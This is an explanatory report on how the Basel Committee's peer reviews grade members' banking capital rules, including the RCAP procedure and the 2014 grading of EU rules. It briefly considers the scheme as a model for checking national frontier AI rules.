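# Basel peer reviews as a template for monitoring national AI rules

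## Why the Basel Committee checks its members' rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agree minimum standards for banks operating across borders, such as how much of their lending must be funded with their owners' money. These standards have no legal force of their own, so each member has to write them into its domestic rules, a step regulators call transposition. Since 2012, members have compared one another's rules with the agreed text and published a grade under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP).

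### A committee with no legal powers

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, soon after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets. In its own history, the Committee singles out the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank. The membership has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the Committee's *Organisation and governance* page. A jurisdiction here is a country or the European Union. Eight of the 28 are EU member states that share the Union's banking rules, so there are 20 sets of rules to assess. The Committee's current timetable has 19 because it omits Russia, whose central bank is still on the membership list but has no access to meetings.

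The Committee's members are regulators, not governments. The United States sends the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other federal agencies; China sends its central bank and its financial regulator. Members decide by consensus, and their officials are supposed to have the authority to commit their own institutions, but they cannot commit a legislature. When a standard requires legislation, keeping the promise to adopt it depends on legislators who were not part of the agreement.

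Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2018). It relies instead on its members' commitments, which include putting the standards into domestic rules by an agreed deadline and undergoing reviews of how consistent those rules are with the standards. The standards are minimums, so members may go further. A member that cannot avoid departing from the literal text should seek the closest possible equivalent.

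### The capital ratio

When assessors want to know how much a weak capital rule matters, they look at its effect on banks' capital ratios:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes, and most of it is the owners' stake. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, and the bank stays solvent as long as some capital remains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, low for safe assets and high for risky ones, and adds up the results.

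This example uses an invented bank with $1,000 million of assets and $54 million of capital. The weights in the third column are ones US regulators use. The example assumes that they are also the internationally agreed weights, and that one country then lowers the mortgage weight from 50% to 35%.

| Asset | Amount ($m) | Agreed weight | Risk-weighted ($m) | Weaker national weight | Risk-weighted ($m) |
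|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 35% | 140 |
| Company loans | 400 | 100% | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | | 540 |

The ratio is 54 ÷ 600, or 9.0%, with the agreed weights and 54 ÷ 540, or 10.0%, with the weaker ones. The bank looks a percentage point safer, although its loans and capital are the same. The difference can also decide whether a bank meets the minimum. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets (with lower minimums of 6% and 4.5% for capital of better quality). If the bank had $45 million of capital, it would fall short under the agreed weights, at 7.5%, but pass under the national ones, at 8.3%.

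A country can get the same inflated ratio by overstating capital, the top half of the fraction. If its regulators count $6 million of something that the agreed text excludes, the ratio becomes 60 ÷ 600, which is again 10%.

Some banks, with their supervisor's permission, use internal models instead of the standard weights, and the models usually give smaller numbers. The latest standards therefore include an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approaches would give. In the Basel Committee's own worked example, risk-weighted assets total 76 under the bank's chosen methods and 140 under the standard ones, so the bank has to use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. A cruder backstop, the leverage ratio, ignores risk weights. For the invented bank it would be about 5.4% whichever weight applied to mortgages. The Congressional Research Service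 explains the need for this ratio by pointing to the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the securities then lost far more than anyone had expected.

### From agreed text to national rule

A bank that falls below the 8% minimum breaks a national rule, because Basel rules do not legally bind banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's regulations in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) define the ratio of common equity (the best-quality capital) to risk-weighted assets in much the same way as the Basel text, and American regulators have set the same minimums of 4.5%, 6% and 8%. Under American law, a bank that drops below any of these minimums counts as undercapitalised. It then has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and may not make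 payouts to shareholders in the meantime.

Countries differ in what they treat as law, so the RCAP needs a test for whether a country has adopted a standard in its domestic rules. Under the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), assessors accept laws and regulations, as well as guidelines and other documents that banks and supervisors treat as binding. These documents must be public and clearly written, courts must be expected to uphold them, and breaking them must have the same practical consequences as breaking a law. Guidance that banks are free to ignore does not count, even if its wording closely follows the Basel text.

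### The temptation to go easy

Capital requirements protect against losses, but they also limit how much a bank can lend and how fast it can grow. A country that writes a weak version of a standard into its national rules lets its banks do more business on the same capital than foreign competitors can.

The costs of a lenient capital rule fall more widely than the gains. The Congressional Research Service describes capital as making a bank's owners bear the first losses, before deposit insurance, central bank lending or an emergency rescue is used. When a bank has less capital, more of the loss falls on those public funds. If the bank operates internationally, some of it may well fall on creditors and markets abroad. The country with the lenient rule therefore keeps most of the gain but shares the risk with others, and every other member has the same incentive to be lenient.

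The worry about uneven national rules is older than the RCAP. In the early 1980s, as the Latin American debt crisis began, Committee members saw capital ratios at the main international banks worsen while the risks grew. According to *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*, a Saylor Academy teaching text, Congress feared that differences in national requirements would hurt US banks, and it passed a law in 1983 partly to push American regulators towards a capital increase that other countries would also make. This led to the first Basel accord in 1988, which set a minimum capital ratio of 8%. The Basel Committee says the accord was meant to make the banking system more stable and to end the competitive inequality that came from differing national rules. The second aim explains why members care how others write the standard into national rules even when their own banks are sound, since a strict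 country's banks remain at a disadvantage if its competitors quietly soften the standard.

A banker might object, with some merit, that a weak rule first endangers the country that adopts it, because that country's own deposit insurance fund pays when a bank fails. Members may also depart from the text for reasons other than favouring their banks, such as a domestic market that the drafters did not have in mind. RCAP assessors ask for these reasons and record them, but do not raise the grade because of them.

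Countries are still drawn towards lighter rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that since 2025 US regulators have issued final and proposed rules that would together reduce the capital banks must hold. A country whose rules are stricter than the Basel minimum can relax them and still comply, so these changes alone do not put the United States below it. To find out whether a changed rule still complies, someone has to compare its text with the Basel standard.

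### What the RCAP monitors

Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, made that comparison more pressing. At the height of the crisis, many investors and other observers no longer believed the capital ratios that banks reported. In January 2012, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee endorsed the RCAP to monitor how members implemented the new standards. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP* overview, the programme covers timeliness, consistency and outcomes.

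The Committee relies on members to report their own progress in adopting its standards, and it publishes their answers on a colour-coded dashboard. According to the Committee, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules for all the final Basel III standards by the end of September 2026; the agreed date was 1 January 2023. The dashboard records only whether rules exist, so a country can publish on time and still leave out much of what the standards require.

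The consistency check needs outsiders. A team of experts from other members compares the domestic rules with the Basel text and proposes a grade on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Between 2012 and 2016, such teams reviewed every member's capital rules. They then reviewed the liquidity standards, which concern a bank's ability to find cash under stress, and the limits on a bank's exposure to a single counterparty, finishing in 2025. The current round covers the leverage ratio and the revised method for risk-weighted assets, which the Committee published between 2017 and 2020. The last report is due in the second quarter of 2030.

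The Committee checks outcomes by studying the banks themselves. Two banks can follow the same rule and still calculate different risk-weighted assets, either because one has riskier loans or because they apply the rule differently. Its thematic studies try to separate these causes. The Committee runs them only when it sees a need, and it is waiting for members to finish implementing the latest reforms before it examines risk-weighted assets again.

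RCAP consistency assessors examine a country's rules, not how well it supervises its banks. Once they find that a rule matches the Basel standard, the Basel Committee does not expect them to verify that banks follow it. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision through their Financial Sector Assessment Program. Among other things, they check compliance with the Committee's *Core principles for effective banking supervision*, which cover matters such as a supervisor's powers and its readiness to step in early. Their teams consider the full range of supervisory practice as part of a wider analysis of risks to the country's financial system.

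The invented bank shows how much this leaves out. An RCAP team would notice that the country had cut the weight on mortgages to 35%. But suppose the country had kept the agreed 50%, and the bank had recorded $100 million of company loans as mortgages. Its risk-weighted assets would fall from $600 million to $550 million and its ratio would rise from 9.0% to 9.8%, nearly as much as under the weaker rule. The country's rules would still deserve the top grade. The national supervisor is responsible for catching the bank, and the IMF and the World Bank assess how well the supervisor does its job.

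The Basel Committee is a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates and monitors the financial reforms that the G20 governments have agreed on. The RCAP contributes to that monitoring. The FSB also runs its own peer reviews, which compare countries without grading them.

### The same question for frontier AI

The European Union, the United States and South Korea are among the jurisdictions writing their own rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A government that hopes to attract or keep frontier developers, the companies that train these models, plausibly has some of the same reasons to be lenient with them that it has with banks, because the business is in its own country and part of any harm may occur elsewhere.

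Published grades like Basel's could show whether each country's frontier AI rules match an agreed standard, but only once such a standard exists. They could not show whether developers obey those rules. If a company skipped a safety test required by a law that had earned the top grade, assessors who read only the law would not find out.

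## How a Basel assessment is carried out and graded

A Basel assessment begins with a country comparing its own rules with the agreed text and ends about a year later with a published grade that the country has no vote on. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* sets out the procedure. The edition published on 3 December 2025 includes new instructions for the Committee's current reviews of the leverage ratio and of the revised method for risk-weighted assets. Some of the changes since earlier editions make the grading stricter, while others leave more to the assessors' judgement.

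### Preparing the assessment

The Basel Committee now plans for an assessment to start about twelve months before the report comes out, compared with about nine in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments* (2022). The extra time comes at the beginning, when the Committee's Secretariat prepares a self-assessment form for the jurisdiction. The timing of the later steps has not changed.

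| Months before publication | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 14–12 | Secretariat | Prepares the self-assessment form |
| 12–9 | Secretary General of the Committee | Chooses the Team Leader |
| 9 | Team Leader and Secretariat | Set up the Assessment Team and the Review Team |
| 9–6 | Team Leader and jurisdiction | Agree the scoping note |
| 8–6 | Jurisdiction | Submits its self-assessment |
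| 6–4 | Assessment Team | Compares the rules with the Basel text and drafts its findings |
| 4–3 | Jurisdiction and Assessment Team | Exchange data and discuss the draft and its preliminary grades |
| 3–2.5 | Jurisdiction | Comments on the draft and makes any last rule changes before the cut-off date |
| 2.5–1.5 | Assessment Team, then Review Team | Revise and check the draft |
| 1–0 | Basel Committee | Receives, approves and publishes the report |

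The Team Leader is usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank. The Secretariat consults the leader and picks the assessors from a roster of experts at members' and observers' institutions. Assessors must be independent of the jurisdiction they assess. The Secretariat also looks for a geographical mix and, where possible, for people who can check translations of the rules. Typically, six assessors review one jurisdiction's rules on risk-weighted assets, while a team of four reviews the leverage ratio rules of several jurisdictions at once.

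The Team Leader and the jurisdiction then agree on a scoping note. It lists the standards under review, the timetable and a sample of banks, whose figures the team will use to measure the effect of any deviation. These banks should normally hold at least 60% of the on- and off-balance-sheet assets of all banks in the jurisdiction that are subject to the standard. The sample should also represent the country's different types of bank, with a focus on those that operate internationally. Because the country helps choose the sample, it could favour banks that a weak rule barely affects. The Secretariat may therefore recommend which banks to include.

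Some parts of the Basel text let each country choose between options. The assessment report lists these choices for information, but they do not affect the grade.

### Which documents count as rules

Banks may take their orders from an act of parliament, a regulation, a circular or a guideline, depending on the country. The Basel Committee has seven tests for deciding whether such a document is binding enough to count:

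1. It has a clear place in the country's hierarchy of laws and regulations.
2. It is public and easy to find.
3. The authorities have communicated it properly, and both banks and supervisors treat it as binding.
4. Courts would be expected to uphold it if someone challenged it, and precedent supports this.
5. Banks understand the consequences of breaking it, which are the same in practice as for breaking a law.
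6. Its language is clear and matches the Basel text in substance and spirit.
7. Its content is likely to stay in force for the foreseeable future.

If a central bank puts a technical definition in a circular, the assessors can probably count it as long as the circular is public, banks obey it and courts have upheld similar ones. A circular sent privately to the banks fails the publicity test, even if they follow it faithfully. The Committee still expects the key elements of a standard to be in laws and regulations, with only clarifications left to guidance.

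A document can pass the test of whether banks treat it as binding even if it carries no penalty of its own. Assessors consider whether banks believe that ignoring it would bring either a specific penalty or the regulator's general displeasure. The document must still pass the test on consequences.

Assessors can reuse an earlier team's conclusions about a type of document if the country's legal framework has not changed. They can also start reviewing draft rules, but only final rules count towards the grade.

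### Comparing the texts

Two assessors cover each area. The lead assessor goes through the Basel standard line by line, looks for its substance anywhere in the domestic rules, and flags any domestic rule that is not clearly compliant. The second assessor then reviews the flagged items and usually removes some, for instance because different wording leads to the same result in practice.

This arrangement is better at catching false alarms than omissions. The second assessor does not normally read the domestic rules in full, so may never see a gap the lead assessor missed. The March 2018 edition of the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional Assessments Handbook* called this a "limited" four-eyes review, and the 2022 edition kept the phrase. The current edition drops "limited" but keeps the same division of work. The country's self-assessment may reveal a gap that both assessors overlooked,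 provided the country has noticed it and admits it.

The team sends the remaining items to the jurisdiction and asks for explanations and data. It deals mainly with the country's bank regulators, but it may also meet banks without the regulators present. These meetings help it judge how much a deviation matters when there are no figures. In 2018, the Basel Committee called visits to the country the best way to understand such issues and expected them as a general principle. Since 2022, the Team Leader has decided whether a visit is necessary.

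### No credit for stricter rules elsewhere

A stricter national rule counts as compliant, but it does not make up for a weaker rule elsewhere.

Suppose a hypothetical bank has $60 million in capital and, under the Basel text, $520 million in risk-weighted assets. A weak national rule on mortgages lowers its risk-weighted assets by $20 million, and a strict national rule on company loans raises them by $30 million, so the bank reports $530 million. Its capital ratio is therefore 11.3%, compared with 11.5% under the Basel text. The national rules are tougher overall for this bank, but the assessors still count the full $20 million reduction against the country.

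An edition of the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional Assessments Handbook* from before 2018 allowed, as an exception, a stricter measure to compensate for a gap if it addressed that gap "fully and directly". The 2018 edition removed the exception.

The present rule is hard on a country that is strict overall, but letting its strict rules make up for its weak ones would also cause problems. Assessors would have to decide how much extra caution about company loans makes up for leniency on mortgages. A bank that lent only to home buyers would also benefit from the weak mortgage rule without being affected by the strict rule on company loans.

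### How much a deviation matters

The grade depends mainly on materiality, which is how much a deviation affects, or could affect, financial stability or fair competition between jurisdictions. Where the effect can be calculated, the team asks for data on the sample banks and works out what their ratios would be under the Basel rule.

Suppose a bank has capital of 60 and reports risk-weighted assets of 500, for a capital ratio of 60 ÷ 500, or 12.0%. If the Basel rule would put those assets at 520, the ratio would be 60 ÷ 520, or 11.5%. The national rule makes the bank look safer by raising its ratio almost half a percentage point above what it would be under the Basel rule. The team calculates this difference for the sample banks and adds up the effects of the deviations. If it cannot get the data, it uses substitutes, such as the number of banks in the affected line of business.

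The Basel Committee does not fix how large an effect must be before it lowers the grade, so an outsider who knew that a rule inflated capital ratios by half a percentage point could not work out the grade from the Handbook. The edition from before 2018 referred to materiality thresholds, which the Committee described as guidelines and not hard limits, but its section on materiality gave no figures. In 2018 the Committee dropped the reference from its instructions on materiality and grading. Neither the 2022 edition nor the current one contains numerical thresholds.

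Some deviations matter only in combination, because of the output floor, which keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard approaches. Suppose the bank's own models produce risk-weighted assets of 500, and the standard approaches, as written into national rules, produce 650. The national rules contain two deviations, each of which lowers the standard figure by 30. Correcting either one alone raises the floor to 493, which is still below 500 and has no effect, but correcting both raises it to about 515, which adds about 15 to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

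| Calculation | Standard figure | Floor (72.5%) | Figure the bank must use | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules as written | 650 | 471 | 500 | 12.0% |
| One deviation corrected | 680 | 493 | 500 | 12.0% |
| Both deviations corrected | 710 | 515 | 515 | 11.7% |

Assessors who tested the two deviations one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. For the overall grade, the Committee therefore has assessors remove all deviations at once and recalculate the total.

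Other requirements have no number attached, such as those on how a bank manages its internal models or what it tells the public. Assessors judge a gap in these rules by how much uncertainty it creates about the bank's capital calculation or the quality of its risk management. They also consider how many banks and how much business it affects, and whether the provision is missing entirely or only in part. The 2022 edition said that such assessments rest largely on "subjective judgment". The current edition says "expert judgment" instead, but the assessors' task has hardly changed.

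If a deviation is not significant today, the assessors must also ask whether there is a reasonable chance that it will become significant within three years. Suppose that national rules give commercial property loans a weight of 60% where the Basel text requires 100%, and that the bank has only 10 in these loans. The weaker weight lowers its risk-weighted assets by 4 and raises its capital ratio by about 0.1 of a percentage point. If the bank increased these loans to 100 while its capital and reported risk-weighted assets stayed the same, the reduction would be 40, and its ratio under the Basel text would be 11.1% instead of the reported 12.0%.

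Assessors must judge how likely such a shift is. They can use economic forecasts from the International Monetary Fund or data from rating agencies, and they consider whether the market's structure makes the shift less likely. They must write down their assumptions so that reviewers can check them. They must not assume that the country will tighten the rule later, even if it has announced plans to do so. When evidence is limited, the Committee wants them to be conservative, which presumably means leaning towards treating the deviation as material.

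Liquidity raises a similar problem over a shorter period, because a bank's cash position can change quickly. When teams reviewed the Liquidity Coverage Ratio standard, the Basel Committee had them collect data for three dates and focus on the date with the highest impact.

### Corrections before the cut-off date

About three months before publication, the jurisdiction receives a draft report with preliminary grades. It can dispute the findings or change its rules. The team has to consider its comments, but the Committee does not want the report to be negotiated.

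Such a change, called a rectification, counts towards the grade if the new rule is final by the cut-off date, which falls two and a half to three months before publication. The rule should generally apply to banks by then too, although the authorities may allow a transition, in principle of no more than six months. The country sees the draft before the cut-off date, so it learns its likely grade while it can still improve it. It may have only a few weeks to do so, but it will already know about many of the problems from its self-assessment and the team's questions.

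A jurisdiction that needs more time can ask the Committee to move the cut-off date, usually by no more than one quarter. The Team Leader considers whether the planned change would be binding, whether it would make a material difference, and whether the country has a specific reason for being late. A change that misses the cut-off date does not affect the published findings.

### From component grades to an overall grade

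Each component of a standard receives its own grade. The revised rules on risk-weighted assets have eight components, including the output floor and disclosure, and the leverage ratio has four. There is also an overall grade on the same four-step scale. In 2014, for example, the United States was graded largely compliant overall and the European Union materially non-compliant, the old name for the third grade.

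The definitions changed between the 2022 and 2025 editions. The middle column below gives the combined effect of all deviations on financial stability or on fair competition between countries.

| Grade | Combined effect of deviations (2025) | Main conditions in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or a very low probability of any | The rules met all minimum provisions, with no material differences |
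| Largely compliant | Limited | The rules missed only minor provisions, with limited impact |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant | The rules missed key provisions, or differences could have a material impact |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard | Differences could have a severe impact, or the country had not adopted the standard |

Under the 2022 wording, leaving out a key provision was enough for the third grade, whatever the measured effect of the omission. The current definition refers only to the combined effect of deviations. A country that omits an important safeguard its banks would rarely need could, in theory, get a better grade now than before. Assessors would still have to treat the missing provision as a deviation and consider whether it might matter within three years.

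The third grade used to be called "materially non-compliant", which can sound worse than "non-compliant". The Basel Committee's press releases had to explain that it was one notch above the lowest grade. The Committee renamed it in October 2025 for "greater clarity", according to a note on its web page for the 2022 edition.

To grade a component, the team starts with the combined effect of the deviations it can measure, which gives a preliminary grade. It then considers the deviations it cannot measure, which can lower the grade but never raise it. Finally, the team checks that the result fits the definition of the grade and explains any new consideration that influenced it.

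The team determines the overall grade by the same steps, using the deviations from all components together. Because their effects add up, several small deviations in different components could in principle make the overall grade worse than the grade for any single component.

The overall grade should also be no more than one notch above the worst component grade. If a country is compliant on seven components and partially non-compliant on the eighth, its overall grade should be no better than largely compliant. If it is non-compliant on the eighth, its overall grade should be no better than partially non-compliant.

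This was still a firm limit in the 2018 edition. The Basel Committee changed it to a "soft expectation" in the 2022 edition, and the current edition keeps that wording. A team can now exceed the limit if it explains why. The flexibility makes sense where a component has little bearing on banks' safety, because one poor grade could otherwise distort the overall result. But it also lets a country that neglected one component argue for a top overall grade, which the firm limit ruled out.

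### The default grade for late rules

If a jurisdiction has not published final rules for every applicable component by a set date, the Basel Committee lists it as non-compliant by default, which requires almost no judgement. The date was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and is 1 January 2028 for the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. The 2022 edition had no such procedure, although its definition of non-compliant already covered countries that had not adopted a standard.

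The default grade stays in the summary of grades on the Committee's website until the jurisdiction publishes its final rules. The Committee then changes it to "to be determined" until a team has completed the assessment. A jurisdiction can therefore remove the default grade by publishing weak rules, though the assessors may later grade those rules poorly.

The dates are generous, because members had agreed to apply the final Basel III standards from 1 January 2023. A country can be three years late with its leverage ratio rules, and five years late with its rules on risk-weighted assets, before the default grade applies.

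The same dates matter for countries that publish on time but give their banks longer to adjust than the Basel text allows. Assessors treat the extra time as a deviation, measure its effect as of the set date, and report how that effect will shrink afterwards. If a country's transition has ended by the set date, there should be no effect left to measure, even if its banks had lighter requirements for several years.

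### Review, approval and follow-up

A Review Team of three or four people checks the draft. Its members come from the Committee's working groups and the Secretariat and must be independent of both the assessed jurisdiction and the Assessment Team. They consider whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations and consistent with earlier assessments. The Policy and Standards Group, which maintains the assessment method, also receives the draft, but without the grades. It discusses the report only if the report raises questions about the method or the meaning of the Basel text.

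The full Committee then approves the report by consensus. The assessed jurisdiction may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If the other members cannot all agree, the report records minority views in footnotes, so a dissenting member apparently cannot block publication. The Committee publishes the report with the jurisdiction's response.

A country that later makes significant improvements can ask for a better grade without waiting for another full assessment. The Secretariat checks the new rules and makes a recommendation, and the Basel Committee decides. Future assessment teams should normally re-examine any deviation that was material or potentially material. Until then, a country that changes nothing does not have to report anything. In 2018, though, the Committee was publishing yearly updates on what assessed countries had done or planned to do about the findings.

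### Can members judge one another fairly?

Every assessor works for an institution whose own country's rules may be reviewed next. Because these officials meet regularly and expect to be graded themselves, they have some reason to go easy on their colleagues. Members also have a reason to be strict, because a lenient grade lets another country's banks compete while holding less capital. Procedural rules can make favours harder to grant and easier to detect, though they cannot determine which motive is stronger.

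The best protection against leniency is probably the published list of deviations. The team has to report even those it considers immaterial and explain why. Anyone who knows the subject can then challenge the reasoning, although checking the calculations would require the banks' data. It also helps that the assessed country has no vote and that the Policy and Standards Group does not see the grades, so its members cannot easily trade a reading of the Basel text for a better result.

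The Review Team is a weaker check. It concentrates on the material and potentially material findings in the draft, and the Committee asks it whether the assessors have put substance before form. It can question a grade that looks too generous for the deviations listed. But if the lead assessor missed a gap in the domestic rules, the second assessor and the Review Team are unlikely to find it, because both work mainly from what the lead assessor flagged.

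The Committee has loosened some controls since 2018. At that time, the Peer Review Board, a small group of senior officials that includes the Committee's chair, had to clear every report. The board now steps in only when the country or one of the teams refers a dispute to it. Visits have become optional, and the one-notch limit has become guidance. The Committee has made the process stricter in other ways, by introducing the default grade and generally requiring teams to count a deviation in every component it affects. The 2022 edition let them count it only in the component it affected most.

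The largest remaining area of judgement is the line between "limited" and "significant". Given the same half a percentage point, one careful team could grade a country largely compliant and another could grade it partially non-compliant, which sounds much more like a failure. Without thresholds, the main restraint is precedent. Assessors must compare a deviation with those in earlier reports, and the Review Team checks whether the grade is consistent with them.

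## The European Union, graded materially non-compliant in 2014

On 5 December 2014, the Basel Committee graded the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade. No jurisdiction had received such a low final grade before. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) covers the nine EU member states that belonged to the Committee at the time: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which has since left the Union.

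The main law under review was the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which had applied directly to about 8,000 banks since January 2014. Earlier EU banking laws had left each member state to write the rules into national law. A companion directive still worked that way, so the assessors also looked at national rules.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2012) had already graded a draft of the law, the version that EU governments agreed in May 2012. The 2012 team graded the same 14 components but gave no overall grade because the law was unfinished.

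| Component | Draft law, October 2012 | Final law, December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of application | Compliant | Compliant |
| Transitional arrangements | Compliant | Compliant |
| Definition of capital | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Capital buffers | Compliant | Compliant |
| Credit risk: standard weights | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Credit risk: internal ratings | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant |
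| Securitisation | Compliant | Largely compliant |
| Counterparty credit risk | Largely compliant | Non-compliant |
| Market risk: standard method | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Market risk: internal models | Compliant | Compliant |
| Operational risk: simpler methods | Largely compliant | Compliant |
| Operational risk: advanced methods | Largely compliant | Compliant |
| Supervisory review | Compliant | Compliant |
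| Disclosure | Compliant | Compliant |

In 2014, the Basel review graded eight components of the EU's rules compliant and four largely compliant. The grade for counterparty credit risk fell two notches between the draft and the final law, more than any other component's, to non-compliant. The overall grade was materially non-compliant, one notch higher.

### Measuring the effects

Mark Zelmer, a Canadian bank regulator, led the 2014 team, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They examined 54 differences between the EU rules and the Basel text and classed seven as material, one as potentially material and 46 as immaterial. Their sample of 20 banks included all 14 EU banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system, as well as the European subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Credit Suisse.

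The team never saw figures for individual banks. To keep the banks anonymous, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, ran the calculations and gave the team summaries. The assessors accepted the quality of the data in good faith, although the EBA was also one of the authorities that signed the EU's response. However, the EU had to show that a difference was not material, and some of the EBA's results were very unflattering.

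The team sorted the effects on banks into three bands (moderate, significant and severe) and reported how many banks fell into each. It did not publish how many percentage points each band represented.

| Material deviation | Effect on the sample banks |
|---|---|
| Derivatives exempt from the credit valuation adjustment charge | Severe at five |
| Government debt left out of internal ratings | Significant at four, moderate at one |
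| Small-business discount, internal ratings | Significant at three, nearly severe at two |
| Small-business discount, standard weights | Moderate at about six, nearly significant at two |
| Splitting of mortgages | Moderate at five |
| Holdings in insurers | Moderate at two |
| Lower charge for closely correlated currencies | Moderate at one, nearly significant at one |

Most of these effects are on the common equity ratio. The currency effect is on risk-weighted assets for market risk alone.

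The 2012 review gives figures in percentage points, though for fewer banks. The team asked 33 banks to calculate their ratios under both the draft law and the Basel text, and 13 sent nearly complete answers. Ten of them would have overstated their common equity ratio by up to half a percentage point, and the other three by more than one point. These figures cannot replace those missing from 2014, because the law changed in between, but they show that the largest overstatements were concentrated in a few banks.

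### The derivatives exemption

The worst grade came from an exemption for certain derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate of interest for ten years and receive a variable one. Interest rates then fall, and the manufacturer can expect to pay the bank €10 million more than it gets back. The contract is now an asset for the bank, but it is worth less than €10 million because the manufacturer might go bankrupt before it pays.

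If the chance of bankruptcy is 2%, and the bank would lose 60% of what it was owed, a simplified calculation of the expected loss is:

€10 million × 0.02 × 0.6 = €0.12 million

The bank takes this amount off the value of the contract. The deduction is called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). If the manufacturer's business deteriorates and the chance of bankruptcy rises to 8%, the adjustment grows to €0.48 million. The bank has then lost €0.36 million, even though the manufacturer has not missed a payment.

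Basel III requires banks to hold capital against such losses. EU law waived the requirement for contracts with pension funds, with governments and local authorities whose debt had a risk weight of zero, and with almost all non-financial companies. International accounting rules have no such exemption, so a bank could have to report a loss on a contract for which it had never had to hold this capital.

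A charge of this kind adds to risk-weighted assets. The invented bank from the first section had $54 million of capital and $600 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9.0%. If the full charge added $40 million to its risk-weighted assets, the ratio would fall to 8.4%.

The EU legislators granted the exemption partly to keep banks from passing the cost of extra capital on to non-financial companies. Another EU law had already spared most of these companies the cost of putting up collateral, by excusing them from settling their derivatives through a clearing house. The legislators also wanted to limit disruption in the market for government debt.

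The assessors accepted part of the technical case for the exemption. The charge depends on how markets price a client's credit risk, and many of the exempt clients have no such price, so banks have to use substitutes. But the assessors found the exemption hard to justify. It gave clients a reason to deal with EU banks instead of foreign ones, and it could let banks avoid the charge by trading through a bank that benefited from the exemption. National supervisors in the EU also disagreed about whether they could demand extra capital to make up for the exemption.

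The 2012 draft exempted only pension funds. The first team called that non-compliant with the Basel text but judged, without figures, that the likely effect was too small to justify a grade below largely compliant. The Basel Committee's press release at the time, *Implementation of capital standards*, pointed out that grading drafts left the EU and the United States time to close the gaps. The EU legislators instead widened this gap by exempting governments and companies as well. In November 2013, they also ensured that a contract would stay exempt until it matured, even if the company later lost its exemption. The 2012 grade had given them little warning on this point.

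### Government debt and internal ratings

If a bank allowed to use internal models could choose between methods loan by loan, it would use its own borrower ratings where they produced lower risk weights and the standard weights everywhere else. The Basel text in force in 2014 therefore let such a bank keep the standard weights permanently only for minor business units and for asset types that were small and not very risky.

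EU law also let banks keep government debt on the standard weights permanently. The standard weight was zero for most of this debt, whereas a bank's own ratings would typically have produced a small positive weight. Even a small weight matters when a bank owns a lot of government bonds. For example, a bank with €50 billion of capital, €400 billion of risk-weighted assets and €100 billion of government bonds weighted at zero has a capital ratio of 12.5%. If the bonds had a weight of 10%, the ratio would be 12.2%.

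Government debt that the sample banks had permanently or temporarily left out of their internal ratings made up 9% of their total exposures in 2014. The first team had found an average of about 5.5% at 16 banks in 2012, with one bank at around 20%. The European Commission correctly objected at the time that nobody had estimated the effect on capital, and the later team did the calculation.

The EU authorities also objected in 2014 that the calculation assumed all the government debt would move to internal ratings, when the Basel text would have allowed banks to leave some of it out, at least temporarily. The assessors therefore probably overstated the effect, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

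### The discount for small businesses

The EU multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619, or 8 ÷ 10.5. This cancels out the 2.5% buffer that Basel III added to the 8% minimum. With a risk weight of 100%, €100 million of these loans would need €10.5 million of capital, and the discount brings this down to €8 million.

EU officials said the discount responded to local economic conditions and that they would review it by 2017. That explanation doesn't fit loans to borrowers outside the EU, which the law also covered. A loan to a workshop in Brazil, for example, qualified for the same discount as a loan to one in Spain, where credit was scarce at the time. The discount applied under both the standard weights and internal ratings, so it affected the grades of two components.

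### Mortgages and insurers

The EU had a better case on these two deviations. Basel gave a home loan the low risk weight of 35% only if the property was worth substantially more than the loan. EU law split a larger loan in two, applying the 35% weight to the part up to 80% of the property's value and a 100% weight to the rest.

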